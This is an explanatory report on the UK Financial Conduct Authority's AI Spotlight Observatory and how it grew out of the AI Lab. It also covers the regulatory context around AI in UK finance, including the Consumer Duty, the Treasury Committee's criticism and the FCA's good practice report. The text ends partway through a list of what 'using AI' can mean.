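# The FCA's AI Spotlight Observatory: a regulator's public catalogue of AI use in UK finance

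## The Financial Conduct Authority and how it oversees AI

On 19 November 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms and markets in the UK, launched the AI Spotlight Observatory, an online catalogue of practical examples of artificial intelligence in financial services. The examples came from more than 200 organisations. The FCA intended the catalogue for firms, academics and innovators, and described it as a world first. It worked with two companies, the Centre for Finance, Technology and Entrepreneurship (CFTE), which classified and assembled the material, and NayaOne, which built the online platform.

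### What the FCA does

The FCA decides which firms may carry on regulated financial business in the UK, writes rules for them, supervises them, and acts when they break those rules. It regulates conduct, such as whether a lender treats a struggling borrower fairly or whether traders are manipulating a market. Banks and insurers also answer to the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that oversees their financial soundness.

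By law, the FCA has one strategic objective, to ensure that financial markets function well, and three operational objectives. The FCA's *AI Update*, a 2024 paper on how its existing rules apply to AI, lists the operational objectives as securing an appropriate degree of protection for consumers, protecting and enhancing the integrity of the financial system, and promoting effective competition in consumers' interests. A secondary objective requires the FCA to help the UK economy compete internationally and grow over the medium to long term, so long as the FCA stays in line with international standards.

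AI affects consumer protection, market integrity and competition. A model that assesses risk can harm consumers by shutting some of them out of a market altogether. The FCA sees AI partly as a help to market integrity, because it might detect abuse that is hard to catch now, such as manipulation across several markets at once. The competition worry in 2024 was that a few very large technology companies could supply cloud computing and AI models to financial firms on non-negotiable terms.

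Competition and growth best explain why a regulator would publish examples of technology. The FCA argues that innovation lets start-ups challenge established firms, which then have to work harder to keep their customers, and that consumers gain through lower prices and better service. A small firm that cannot see what others do with AI must find out at its own expense or wait. A public catalogue should lower that cost, and the FCA said at the launch that the Observatory would help firms of all sizes to learn from the market. The FCA (2026) also showed its growth motive by filing the launch announcement under two search tags, "AI" and "Growth". Five months earlier, its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi (2026), told an industry audience in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* that finance would be central to making the UK a world-leading AI economy.

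The FCA also has an older reason to collect examples: it needs to know what firms are doing. *The AI Revolution*, a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins, traces the FCA's interest to a 2016 paper on big data in insurance and a 2019 survey of machine learning that it ran with the Bank of England. By 2024 the FCA had made an in-depth understanding of how firms deploy AI its first priority, because any later intervention should be proportionate to the risks. The Observatory may well add to that understanding, though the FCA presents it as a service to the market and not as a supervisory tool. The two roles are slightly in tension, since the FCA encourages firms to adopt AI but must also act when AI harms their customers.

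### Existing rules in place of an AI rulebook

The UK has no AI rulebook for finance. The FCA says on its website that it does not plan to introduce extra regulations for AI and will rely on its existing frameworks. These seldom require or forbid a particular technology, and many set an outcome that firms must achieve but let them choose how. The FCA argues that rules about outcomes adapt better to changes in technology than detailed rules do, and that many of the risks of AI are not unique to AI. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) describes this approach as less prescriptive than the European Union's AI Act and arguably less laissez-faire than the approach in the United States.

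A firm that uses AI on personal data must also comply with data protection law, and the Equality Act 2010 prohibits firms from discriminating based on characteristics such as race or sex. Bodies other than the FCA oversee compliance with these laws.

Instead of writing new rules for AI, the FCA has published examples of how firms use it. Its good practice report, *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October 2026, describes what firms have done well and badly with AI. The report creates no new requirements, but it gives a fair idea of how the FCA interprets existing ones.

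### A bank's chatbot under those rules

Suppose a bank puts a chatbot in its mobile app, and a customer who has just lost her job types that she will miss her next loan payment. The chatbot's reply falls under two general regimes, the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, and no AI rule governs it.

The Consumer Duty came into force in July 2023. It requires firms to act in good faith towards retail customers, avoid causing them foreseeable harm, and support them in pursuing their financial objectives. A firm must design services around the needs of its intended customers, give them information they can use, and provide support that works for them, including for people in vulnerable circumstances. A chatbot that sent customers a link to the repayments page but gave them no way to reach a person would be hard to reconcile with any of these requirements.

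The good practice report includes a case close to hers. One firm kept a live list of signs of vulnerability, which its chatbot used to flag customers who might need a human adviser, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). But the FCA warned firms against relying too heavily on language models to spot vulnerable people without proper tests and safeguards, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin in *Building AI The Right Way* (2026). The FCA also expects customers to understand when a firm is using AI, what the AI's limits are, and what they can do if something goes wrong. The Duty covers bias too, so if the chatbot gave some groups of customers worse outcomes than others, and the bank could not justify the difference objectively, the FCA might conclude that the bank was not acting in good faith.

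The Senior Managers and Certification Regime determines who at the bank answers for the chatbot. One or more senior managers must have overall responsibility for each of a bank's activities and business areas, including any use of AI. The chief operations function is normally responsible for technology systems, and the chief risk function for the firm's risk controls. The executive who runs the lending business would probably answer for what the chatbot tells borrowers. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities and must take reasonable steps to ensure effective control of their part of the business. They need not be experts in the model, but the FCA asks that they understand it well enough to oversee and challenge its use, according to Mondaq's summary of the good practice report.

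The FCA and the Bank of England once asked whether firms should have a dedicated senior manager for AI, and respondents said the existing structures were enough. After the FCA published a review of AI in retail finance in July 2026, the law firm A&O Shearman expected both regimes to stay as they are, with some clarification of how they apply to AI that acts autonomously (*Report issued by the Mills Review*, 2026).

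The bank would still be responsible for the chatbot if it bought it from a software company. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) that the good practice report covers tools a firm builds itself, tools from a supplier, and tools embedded in another system. In each case, the firm is responsible for the outputs and their consequences.

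If the chatbot misleads the customer and she loses money, she can complain to the bank, which must handle the complaint fairly and promptly. If the bank's response does not satisfy her, she can go free of charge to the Financial Ombudsman Service, an independent body that can award redress. She would not have this protection if she had put the same question to an AI company's general-purpose chatbot. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that Rathi told a committee of MPs in October 2026 that tools which give general information, rather than a personal recommendation, fall outside financial regulation. Only 40% of consumers realise that they have no recourse after acting on advice from such tools, according to The Paypers.

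The reach of the existing rules is clearer than how well they work in practice. The FCA found that some firms had deployed AI tools before deciding how to govern them. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) reports that when risks emerged, those firms had no clear route for escalating a problem or challenging a decision. In some cases it is also unclear which rules apply. *Automated Decisions, Human Consequences* (2026), by the law firm TLT, gives the example of an AI system that helps a customer take out insurance. "Arranging" an insurance contract can require FCA authorisation, but the concept dates from a time of human brokers, and firms have to judge for themselves whether their software is doing it.

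### The kinds of AI in question

That chatbot could run on several kinds of software, and the risks vary accordingly. *Machine learning* is the broadest term. Developers give a program many past cases, and the program finds statistical patterns in them instead of following handwritten rules. To detect fraud, for instance, a bank can train a model on past genuine and fraudulent card payments, and the model then scores each new payment by how closely it resembles the fraudulent ones. In *Future evolution of AI technology*, the FCA lists fraud detection, credit decisions and algorithmic trading among uses that go back a decade or more. The FCA also uses machine learning to find scam websites, and says this work raised the number of warnings it issued about firms from 1,410 in 2021 to 1,882 in 2022.

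*Generative AI* is machine learning that produces new material on request, such as text, images or computer code. It includes the language models behind most current chatbots. One firm in the good practice report used AI to improve the wording of its replies to complaints, then tested the new wording on a sample of consumers, who found it clearer. The test was worthwhile because generative systems can write fluent but false answers. A generative chatbot could offer our borrower a payment holiday that the bank does not provide.

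An *AI agent* carries out tasks as well as producing answers. In her June 2026 Bank of England speech, *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden described the step from systems that create content on request to systems that carry out sequences of actions on their own. The person or firm in charge normally sets limits in advance. For example, a savings agent might monitor interest rates and move a customer's money whenever it finds a better account, up to an amount the customer has set.

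An *agentic payment* is a payment such an agent makes for a person or business. For example, a customer might ask an agent to buy a train ticket for under £60. The agent compares fares, chooses one and pays, without the customer approving that particular purchase. If it buys the wrong ticket, the customer, the bank and the agent's supplier have to work out what the customer authorised and who bears the loss. The FCA intends to develop a framework for these cases with industry, other regulators and AI companies, covering how an agent proves its identity and how much authority a customer can delegate to it. Some firms are already trialling agentic payments in the second group of AI Live Testing, a scheme in which firms try out AI applications with the regulator's support (FCA, 2026).

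The same announcement named *neurosymbolic AI* as an emerging approach. It combines a neural network, the pattern-learning software behind most modern AI, with explicit symbols and logical rules. In a check for money laundering, the network might read a customer's documents and pick out unusual transfers, while the rule-based part applies the bank's written criteria to the network's findings. This appeals to regulated firms because a compliance officer can follow the rule-based steps, but can seldom follow how a neural network alone reaches a result. However, the rules don't protect against errors the network makes when reading the documents.

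*Regtech*, short for regulatory technology, is technology that helps firms comply with regulation. It can involve any of these techniques, or no AI at all. The company Theta Lake, for example, sells software that monitors a firm's digital communications for compliance risks. RegTech Analyst's *Theta Lake earns FCA AI Lab spotlight for compliance* describes the software's use in meeting the requirements of MiFID II, a body of European rules on investment services.

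### The FCA's two partners

CFTE is a company that teaches finance professionals about technology. It also works with the FCA on training for companies that develop AI (CFTE, 2026).

NayaOne sells a platform on which banks, insurers and regulators can test AI without exposing real customer data. Its technology also powers the Digital Sandbox, an online testing environment that the FCA runs. In 2024, the sandbox hosted nine teams for a three-month FCA project on detecting market abuse, according to NayaOne's *Precision Synthetic Data for Unmatched AML Standards*.

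## October 2024 to June 2025: the AI Lab and the first online showcase

The Observatory grew out of the AI Lab, a programme through which firms show, test and discuss AI with the FCA. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, announced the Lab on 17 October 2024 in a speech titled *Ten years of FCA innovation*. By then the FCA had spent a decade supporting new financial products and had helped almost 1,000 firms. More than 95 other regulators had copied its Regulatory Sandbox, in which firms test new services in the live market under FCA oversight. Demand was shifting towards AI. Since the FCA made its Digital Sandbox permanent in August 2023, it had received 53 applications for AI projects, almost half the total.

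Rusu said the Lab was meant to help firms overcome obstacles to building AI and to give the FCA a practical understanding of AI that could inform its policy. In June 2025 she said the Lab had launched that January, when it held its first events. The FCA has also given October 2024 as the launch date, and firms could apply from the day of the October speech.

### The parts of the Lab

The Lab began with four parts, the AI Spotlight, the AI Input Zone, the AI Sprint and the Supercharged Sandbox. The FCA added AI Live Testing in April 2025. The Spotlight, where firms present what they have built, led to the Observatory.

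The Input Zone is an online questionnaire. It opened on 4 November 2024, according to A-Team Insight's *FCA AI Innovation Lab*, and closed at the end of January 2025. Tom Whittaker of the law firm Burges Salmon listed its main questions in *FCA seeks stakeholders views about current and future uses of AI*: which uses of AI firms were exploring, what transformative uses might look like in five to ten years, what stood in the way, and whether existing regulation was sufficient. The FCA has since run the exercise twice more. One round asked small firms, usually those with fewer than 100 employees, for their views by 30 January 2026, according to the FCA's *AI Lab* web page. The other, in May and June 2026, collected examples of good and poor practice.

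The Sprint was a workshop at the FCA's London office on 29 and 30 January 2025. Its 115 participants came from industry, universities, regulators, technology companies and consumer groups, according to the FCA's *AI Sprint summary* (2025). They worked in teams, first on how AI in finance might develop over the next five years and then on how the existing rules would apply. Many wanted the FCA to clarify those rules, a request it later addressed in its good practice report.

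The Supercharged Sandbox is for firms at an earlier stage that have an idea but lack the equipment to try it. It adds computing power, AI software and synthetic data (artificial records that resemble real financial ones) to the Digital Sandbox. The chip company Nvidia supplies computing tools, and NayaOne supplies the platform. The first group of firms used the sandbox from September 2025 to January 2026. A second group, which also has access to Anthropic's Claude models, can use it until 31 December 2026. According to its *Supercharged Sandbox* page, the FCA chose 22 of 132 applicants in the first round and 21 of 199 in the second.

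Regtech companies made 38% of the first-round applications, according to the FCA's *Innovation Insights*, compared with 8% of applications in 2025 to the Regulatory Sandbox and Innovation Pathways, a service that helps firms understand how the rules apply to them.

AI Live Testing is for firms that are nearly ready to put an AI system in front of customers. Rusu (2025) explained why the FCA thought it necessary in *AI for growth*. A survey that the FCA runs with the Bank of England had found that 75% of firms already used some form of AI, but mostly for internal work. Senior technology staff kept asking her whether they were allowed to use it with consumers. She told them they were, and Live Testing was a way to give them the confidence to do so. The tests take place in real-world conditions, and Advai, a London company that specialises in testing AI, helps the FCA run them.

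The FCA planned two groups of roughly five to ten firms each, the first to start in October 2025, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA feedback statement 25/5 AI live testing* (2025). The first group included Monzo, NatWest and Santander. The second, of eight firms including Barclays and UBS, began testing in April 2026 and should finish by the end of the year. The FCA plans to publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027. In April 2026 the FCA's Rusu said in *Supporting fintech in the next phase of innovation* that firms had told the regulator the Lab helped cut their development time from a year to three months. She did not say how many firms had reported this or how they had measured it.

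### How the FCA chose firms for the Spotlight

The FCA set out the terms of the first Spotlight in a 2024 participation pack. It invited start-ups, established banks, technology suppliers and others to submit AI products and projects under four themes it had chosen after research and workshops.

Under *bias and fairness*, the FCA wanted products that serve a wide range of consumers, monitor results for unfair treatment, or find and reduce bias during a system's development. A lender might use such a product to check whether its credit model turns down one group of applicants unusually often.

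*Explainability, governance and transparency* covered ways to make AI decisions understandable. The pack's suggestions included records that let others trace how a system reached a decision and screens that help consumers understand decisions about them.

Under *data quality and integration*, the FCA was interested in products that combine data from different sources, keep it accurate and complete, or explain how an AI system infers what a customer prefers or feels.

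*Compliance and automation* was the most commercial of the themes. It covered tools that reduced paperwork, sped up decisions or spotted risks early, so that firms could meet their regulatory duties at lower cost.

The FCA was also willing to consider proposals outside these four themes if they showed significant potential to drive growth, make consumers more resilient or tackle financial crime. This mattered because fraud detection does not obviously fit any of the themes.

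The FCA took applications through the Digital Sandbox website. Anyone who wanted to present in person had to apply by 17 November 2024, a month after Rusu's speech. An internal panel then reviewed the submissions, and the FCA promised successful applicants an answer by 16 December. Applications for the planned web page had no closing date, and the FCA assessed them as they came in.

The FCA listed five criteria:

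- **Theme:** whether the product directly addressed at least one of the four themes.
- **Use of AI:** whether AI was essential to how the product worked and added significant value.
- **Difference:** whether the product differed from what was already on the market.
- **Impact:** whether it had the potential to improve outcomes for consumers, for instance through lower prices or better access, or to make markets more efficient, less risky or more competitive.
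- **Engagement:** whether the applicant would share insights and join discussions in the Lab.

These criteria are sensible for an exhibition of new ideas, but they limit what can be inferred from the showcase. The impact test covered only potential impact, and none of the five criteria required applicants to show that their product had paying users or worked as described. The FCA later asked somewhat more of applicants to the Supercharged Sandbox, where it considers whether the intended outcomes are realistic and can be assessed.

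The test of difference also worked against ordinary uses of AI. A bank running a conventional fraud model on millions of payments a day would have had a weaker case than a start-up with an unusual prototype, even though the bank's model affects far more people. The Spotlight was therefore unlikely to be representative of AI use in UK finance, and the FCA did not design it as a survey.

### The Showcase Day

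The chosen firms could present their work at the FCA's London office on 28 January 2025, the day before the Sprint. The FCA intended the Spotlight products to serve as practical examples for the Sprint's discussions.

In the FCA's *AI Lab Video*, a short film of the January events, Rusu estimates that more than 400 people are in the building. She was probably speaking on the Showcase Day, since the Sprint had only 115 participants. Simran Singh, a technical specialist in the AI Lab, introduces a panel of experts on the four themes. Nader Shwayhat of Bloomberg, the financial data company, describes how hard it is for software that monitors trading calls to follow traders' speech. As an example, he gives a few words of market jargon, which he says are technically English and refer to a German government bond. The software has to understand such phrases over background noise and raised voices.

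The film is a highlights reel, and most of the speakers praise the event. Dave Aron of the research firm Gartner is more cautious, saying that generative AI is the first technology in history to put fluency ahead of accuracy. Ignacio Diaz de Argandona, co-founder of GPTadvisor, says his company wanted to use the Lab to start operating in the UK alongside the regulator.

### The Digital Showcase

The web page took longer. In early 2025, FinTech Global's *Corlytics set to participate in FCA’s AI Spotlight initiative* still described it as forthcoming. Rusu unveiled it at London Tech Week on 9 June 2025, nearly six months after the FCA was due to notify the first successful applicants. In *Supercharging the digital sandbox*, Rusu (2025) said that people often asked her for examples of "what good looks like" and presented the site as a response, though the FCA did not endorse the products on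 it.

She called the site a digital repository, and the FCA now calls it the Digital Showcase. Visitors could browse the companies, filter them by theme or use case, and save their own collections on topics that cut across the themes, such as explainability, fraud detection or sustainability. The FCA requires visitors to sign in to read the showcase.

Corlytics was among the early participants in the Spotlight. It sells technology that helps financial firms deal with their regulatory obligations, which it calls regulatory risk intelligence, and it uses AI in both its products and its internal work. Financial IT carried the company's announcement, *Corlytics Joins FCA’s AI Spotlight Initiative to Drive Responsible Innovation* (2025), three days after the Showcase Day. In it, Corlytics stressed that AI for compliance must be extremely accurate. That is a fair standard, since a tool that missed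 a new obligation could leave its user in breach of the rules. FinTech Global's account of the announcement includes no figures on how accurate Corlytics's AI is.

In addition to the company's web listing, its chief data officer, Oisín Boydell, told A-Team Insight that he had signed up to give talks, mentor other participants and join group sessions. A-Team Insight saw the group format as an advantage because, it said, many firms fear that a private conversation with a regulator will expose their shortcomings and feel safer in a discussion among dozens of organisations.

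The FCA chose Theta Lake, the communications-monitoring company, for the compliance and automation theme. Its software also checks exchanges between people and AI tools, according to Theta Lake's *Shaping the Future of Safe AI in Finance*. An employer would want to know, for example, if an employee pasted a client's details into a chatbot.

### What visitors could not compare

Corlytics and Theta Lake both sell AI for compliance, but Corlytics helps a firm deal with regulatory obligations, while Theta Lake helps it monitor what its staff write and say. The description "Compliance and automation" fits both companies, so it doesn't help a buyer choose between them.

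The themes also overlapped, and the FCA allowed applicants to link several in one submission. A tool that explains a lender's refusals, checks them for bias and records them for the compliance team could fit three of the four. Fairness and explainability are qualities an AI system might have, data quality concerns its inputs, and compliance is a task it might perform. A count of products by theme would therefore have shown little about what firms were using AI to do.

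The use-case filter was more promising, but it needed consistent descriptions to work well. CFTE later noted in its *AI in Finance Observatory* that firms across the industry often describe similar applications in different ways, which makes them hard to compare. One supplier might advertise "transaction intelligence" and another "payment fraud detection" for much the same task.

Judging by the FCA's list of what the Observatory added, the Digital Showcase had no taxonomy, meaning a common set of categories for comparing entries. It also did not distinguish a use case, such as detecting payment fraud, from an implementation, which is one organisation's system for doing it. A visitor who found ten fraud products therefore could not easily tell whether they represented ten different uses of AI or ten versions of the same one.

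## January 2025 to October 2026: practical examples instead of new AI rules

Some firms wanted practical examples years before the FCA put any online. In 2022 the FCA and the Bank of England published a joint paper on how their rules applied to AI, and asked for views. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Sarah Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, recalled that many respondents saw no regulatory barrier to using AI safely. Respondents also suggested that live guidance or examples of best practice could help, because the technology was changing so quickly.

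### What participants asked for at the AI Sprint

The FCA heard a similar request at the AI Sprint in January 2025. The teams first predicted how firms and consumers would use AI over the next five years, including AI financial advisers, automated compliance and agents that act for consumers. They then discussed what would make these uses safe. One idea was a measurable test of when to use AI, such as requiring an AI process to meet standards at least as high as those for a human one. Another was to agree common data standards and definitions so that firms' systems could work together.

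The teams' discussions of existing regulation covered processes within firms, outcomes for consumers and competition in markets. One topic was who should answer for AI under the senior managers regime, according to Linklaters' *FCA shares AI themes and launches AI test service*.

Participants stressed that firms needed to understand how existing rules apply to AI, and they named areas where the FCA could clarify those rules or build on them. They thought that without trust, senior staff would not back new uses of AI and consumers would not take them up. They also wanted closer cooperation among regulators, firms, academics and AI developers, and a safe place to test new systems. This is the FCA's account of an event it hosted, so it is better evidence of what the FCA concluded than of how many firms held each view.

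The FCA dealt with these requests separately. It set up the Supercharged Sandbox for testing. Firms found the rules on data protection, among others, unclear, so the FCA and the Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates this area, wrote to trade associations for more detail. The FCA also kept the AI Spotlight open and planned to add themes based on the uses of AI that the teams had discussed. Explaining the rules took longer than collecting examples of products, and MPs eventually set a deadline for it.

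### The Treasury Committee's criticism

On 3 February 2025, four days after the Sprint ended, the House of Commons Treasury Committee opened an inquiry into AI in financial services. The committee is a cross-party group of MPs that scrutinises the Treasury, the Bank and the FCA. It asked whether the Bank and the FCA should do more to manage AI's effects on consumers and on financial stability. It wrote to AI providers in September and published their answers in October.

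Some of the evidence for the committee's worries came from a survey by the Bank and the FCA, which it heard about in October 2025. Only 34% of management felt they fully understood the complexities of the models they used, according to the UK Parliament transcript. That is worrying because senior managers answer for their firms' AI. The session also covered cyber attacks, operational failures and herding, in which many trading systems react in the same way and make a market swing worse.

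The committee's report, published on 20 January 2026, concluded that the regulators were not doing enough and that their "wait-and-see" approach was exposing the public and the financial system to harm. The committee wanted the FCA and the Bank to run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks that automated systems might trigger. It also asked the FCA to issue guidance by the end of 2026 on what the consumer protection rules require of firms that use AI and how well senior managers must understand the systems they are responsible for, according to Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026).

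The committee also demanded that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers as "critical third parties" by the end of 2026. This status is for suppliers whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system, and it lets financial regulators oversee them directly. The Treasury had held this power for more than a year without using it, and the committee wrote that it could not see why progress was so slow.

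These demands fall well short of an AI rulebook. Matthew Connell, policy director of the PFS, a professional body for financial advisers, welcomed the report but thought good governance could manage the risks without AI-specific regulation, according to CII's *PFS welcomes Treasury Select Committee’s report on AI in financial services*. The dispute was mostly about how much the regulators should do within the existing framework, and how soon.

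### How the regulators replied

The committee published replies from the Treasury, the Bank and the FCA on 16 April 2026. *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (Wiles, 2026) reported that all three rejected the label.

Breeden's letter for the Bank lists a good deal of work on AI. In 2023 the Bank issued principles on how banks should manage the risks of their models, including AI models. In 2026 its supervisors made AI adoption a priority in their talks with firms. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors threats to the financial system as a whole, had so far seen no sign that firms were using generative or agentic AI in ways that would create systemic risk. But it expected the risks to increase, perhaps rapidly.

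Breeden agreed that stress tests were valuable but did not promise one specific to AI. The Bank was instead working through scenarios of how AI might affect the economy and financial markets, partly to make sure that its general stress tests covered a wide enough range of outcomes. It was also working with counterparts abroad to simulate when AI trading agents might herd. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) described this work as testing, but it mainly informs the Bank, whereas the committee had wanted tests that would make firms readier for a shock. The closest example Breeden could give was a pair of scenarios for AI-assisted cyber attacks, which a joint group of authorities and industry had published for firms to test themselves against.

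Breeden had no designations of critical third parties to report. The Treasury replied that it was gathering evidence and expected to make its first decisions during 2026.

The FCA's response relied mostly on work already under way, judging by the summary in Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). The FCA cited a year of extensive contact with firms, the Supercharged Sandbox and its 2024 *AI Update*. It also expected new evidence from the Mills Review, a study of AI in retail finance that its board had commissioned. It repeated that its rules on conduct, governance and consumer protection already applied to AI.

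The "wait-and-see" label was somewhat unfair, since the regulators had rules in force and were following the market closely. But Breeden wrote that the Bank would keep monitoring AI and "not hesitate to act when justified", which is fairly close to what the committee was complaining about. Neither the AI stress tests nor the designations had happened.

The FCA was more willing to compromise on guidance. In March 2026, in response to one of the committee's recommendations, it agreed to share examples of good and poor practice, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Examples suited the FCA's approach because it can revise them whenever practice changes, whereas it normally has to consult before changing a rule. The drawback for firms is that they have to work out whether their own systems are similar enough to the ones the FCA assessed.

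### What firms wanted by July 2026

The UK Government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026), published on 14 July, draws on discussions with industry, regulators and trade bodies, so it shows what firms wanted more reliably than what their customers wanted.

Firms strongly preferred the existing approach, based on principles and outcomes, to a new regime for AI, but they found that existing approach hard to navigate. Guidance was scattered across many sources, and firms often could not see how to get the help that existed. Sandbox places were also limited, and the FCA had turned away most applicants to the Supercharged Sandbox, according to its own figures. Smaller firms and new entrants had the most trouble.

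Firms also kept asking how broad principles apply to particular uses of AI, especially on the Consumer Duty, model risk, explainability and accountability. Participants at the Sprint had asked for much the same thing eighteen months earlier.

The plan's main remedy is a single, authoritative source of guidance from all the relevant regulators. It suggests that a "Financial Services AI adoption Support Hub" could help. The hub would have an information portal describing the regulators' current initiatives and give firms a way to reach supervisors and specialists, for example about an important new use of AI. The plan ranks this area as a high priority but presents the proposal only as something for regulators to consider.

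The Observatory shows what organisations are doing with AI, whereas firms would use that hub to find out what help regulators offer. Reading a catalogue entry also does not put a small firm in touch with a supervisor.

### Good practice without names, and names without judgement

The FCA published its good practice report on 19 October 2026, ahead of the committee's deadline. The report covers consumers, governance and operational resilience, with a section for smaller firms in each area. It contains 20 short case studies. The material on consumers and governance corresponds to the guidance the committee had asked for, but the FCA offers its cases only as illustrations.

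Two of the cases concern dependence on an AI supplier. One firm designed its AI service not to rely on a single provider, which gave it more flexibility if problems arose. The FCA counts this as good practice. Another firm, according to National Law Review, had to redesign a product because its underlying AI model went out of service, which the FCA counts as an area for improvement.

The FCA explains which choice it prefers and why, but it names neither firm, so readers cannot look up the product or contact the supplier. The Observatory does name organisations and describes what they use AI for, but it does not judge how well they use it. If both firms had entries there, the entries might look very similar, and a visitor might not discover that only one firm had a fallback.

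Firms' lawyers also take the good practice report more seriously than the Observatory. Lewis Silkin treats it as a sign of what supervisors are likely to examine. The day after the report was published, *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* (Davidson, 2026) reported lawyers' warnings that supervision and enforcement would follow. Lawyers have a commercial interest in such warnings, and a forecast made within a day is not strong evidence. Still, a firm that ignores the report takes some regulatory risk, while ignoring the Observatory seems to carry no comparable risk.

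### Which of these needs a catalogue can meet

A small insurance broker that wants an AI tool to recommend policies to customers can use a catalogue to see who already does something similar, which suppliers are active, and whether such tools seem to be spreading. The broker can also show a named example to a sceptical board, which should help with the reluctance among senior staff that Sprint participants described. A website can serve thousands of firms at once, while a sandbox has few places. Shared categories might also partly provide the common definitions that the Sprint teams wanted, though the teams were thinking mainly about data.

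The FCA found that some firms had accepted vendors' assurances about AI without testing them. The Observatory does not judge its entries, so it cannot give firms evidence about a supplier's quality. The Adoption Plan proposes a voluntary scheme in which independent assessors would check AI suppliers against agreed standards in areas such as reliability, cybersecurity and data protection. Each firm would remain responsible for how it used the product but would have some evidence to start from.

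The broker would also still not know whether its tool needs FCA authorisation. Another firm's use of a similar tool does not prove that the tool is lawful, and small differences in what the software does for the customer could change whether authorisation is needed. According to TLT, the FCA has acknowledged that the position on AI-generated insurance recommendations is unclear but has not issued definitive guidance.

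The FCA cannot settle all such questions itself, because Parliament sets the boundary of regulation. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that the regulator made this point in guidance for companies planning to offer AI agents. The FCA also warned that some agents may need authorisation at launch and that others may need it later as they develop. Rathi told the Treasury Committee on 13 October 2026 that the boundary might eventually have to move for AI and advice, but that this was a question for society and Parliament. The FCA was not asking for new powers over AI at that stage.

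Banks complain that the same boundary puts them at a competitive disadvantage. Consumers already ask general-purpose chatbots for tips on saving and investing, while a bank that offered a similar service would face strict duties and liability that the chatbot companies do not. Listing banking tools in a catalogue would not change that. The UK Government plan cites the Mills Review's finding that around 26% of UK adults trust tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice. It asks the FCA to study the effects on consumers and competition, then work with the government on a response.

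Liability for agentic payments is another gap. The plan calls for clear legal rules on who is accountable when autonomous agents make transactions, and for a way to resolve disputes. It accepts that this may need legislation. In the meantime, the FCA has asked firms to weigh the liabilities before they accept payments instructed by an AI agent. Describing trials of agentic payments in a catalogue would not settle whether a customer is owed a refund when their agent buys the wrong train ticket.

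Stress testing needs different information, because financial stability depends on how firms' systems behave together. Ten trading systems might each look sensible in a catalogue and still all sell at once in a falling market. Detecting that risk requires simulations like those the Bank is working on. Similarly, a list of firms that use the same cloud provider would not show how badly its failure would damage them.

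Few companies are likely to volunteer their failures for a public listing under their own name. The Adoption Plan therefore proposes that the industry set up a shared, anonymised record of AI incidents and near misses. The FCA also plans to apply its current incident-reporting rules to serious AI failures and near misses.

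## January to October 2026: building a common way to classify AI uses

On 29 January 2026, CFTE announced a collaboration with the FCA that produced the common categories the Digital Showcase lacked. The two organisations planned a programme of industry events and a ten-week course for companies developing AI, called the AI Lab Supercharged Academy. They also planned an AI in Finance Observatory to collect real examples of AI in financial services.

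They said they wanted to spread the lessons of AI experiments beyond the firms that ran them. Colin Payne, the FCA's head of innovation, said the collaboration would turn experiments into "practical learning that firms can use".

In January the plan was to draw these examples from the AI Lab, including the sandbox and the Spotlight. That would have produced a narrow catalogue, since the FCA had chosen Spotlight products partly because they were unusual. By August CFTE was also inviting examples from the rest of the financial services industry.

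### The April demonstration

An invited audience saw the Observatory on 24 April 2026 at an event in the FCA's London office. The FCA held the event with the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), Singapore's central bank and financial regulator. The two regulators had announced an AI partnership in November 2025. The FCA said they would work together to test AI products, exchange regulatory insights and hold events.

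The programme, *Global AI Governance and Innovation Showcase* from CFA UK (a professional body for investment managers and analysts), had three parts. Regulators and innovators from both countries met in the morning. Sessions on AI agents, held with CFA UK, followed after lunch, and the day ended with a graduation ceremony for the Academy. The programme did not mention the Observatory.

Theta Lake, the communications-monitoring company, was one of eight businesses that demonstrated products that day, four from MAS's Pathfinder programme and four from the FCA's AI Spotlight. In a later blog post, Theta Lake wrote that one of its uses of AI was the live demonstration at the "formal launch" of the Observatory. RegTech Analyst used the same phrase, but its article retells the company's post and is not separate evidence.

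There is little independent evidence about the demonstration because the event was closed to the public and held under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Most public information about it comes from CFTE and Theta Lake, which both took part.

"Formal launch" probably meant an unveiling to the people attending. Three days earlier, Rusu had given a speech on the next phase of the AI Lab without mentioning an observatory. In August, CFTE's page for contributors still described the Observatory as something the FCA "is developing". The FCA announced a launch only in November, when it opened the online platform to everyone.

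By then the project had a new name, the AI Spotlight Observatory. The FCA's launch announcement does not mention the old name, so the link between the two is inferred from matching descriptions. In January CFTE listed the Supercharged Academy and the AI in Finance Observatory among its joint projects with the FCA. CFTE's *Building AI-Ready Financial Systems*, a page about its events that autumn, instead listed the Supercharged Academy and the AI Spotlight Observatory. CFTE had also asked for examples of AI use that it could collect and classify, and at the launch the FCA credited it with creating the taxonomy and building the repository. The same two organisations are very unlikely to have built two observatories for the same purpose within ten months.

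The new name ties the project more closely to the AI Spotlight, but CFTE distinguishes between the two. It says the Spotlight makes AI products visible, while the Observatory provides a taxonomy for exploring how organisations use AI.

### What "using AI" can mean

Payne spoke at the April event about why a taxonomy was necessary. According to CFTE's *Colin Payne*, which mostly paraphrases him, an organisation that says it is using AI could mean any of seven things:

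- an idea that a team is exploring
- a proof of concept, built to test whether something is feasible
- a prototype
- a pilot
- an internal tool
- a deployed system
- a production-level solution, which is part of day-to-day operations

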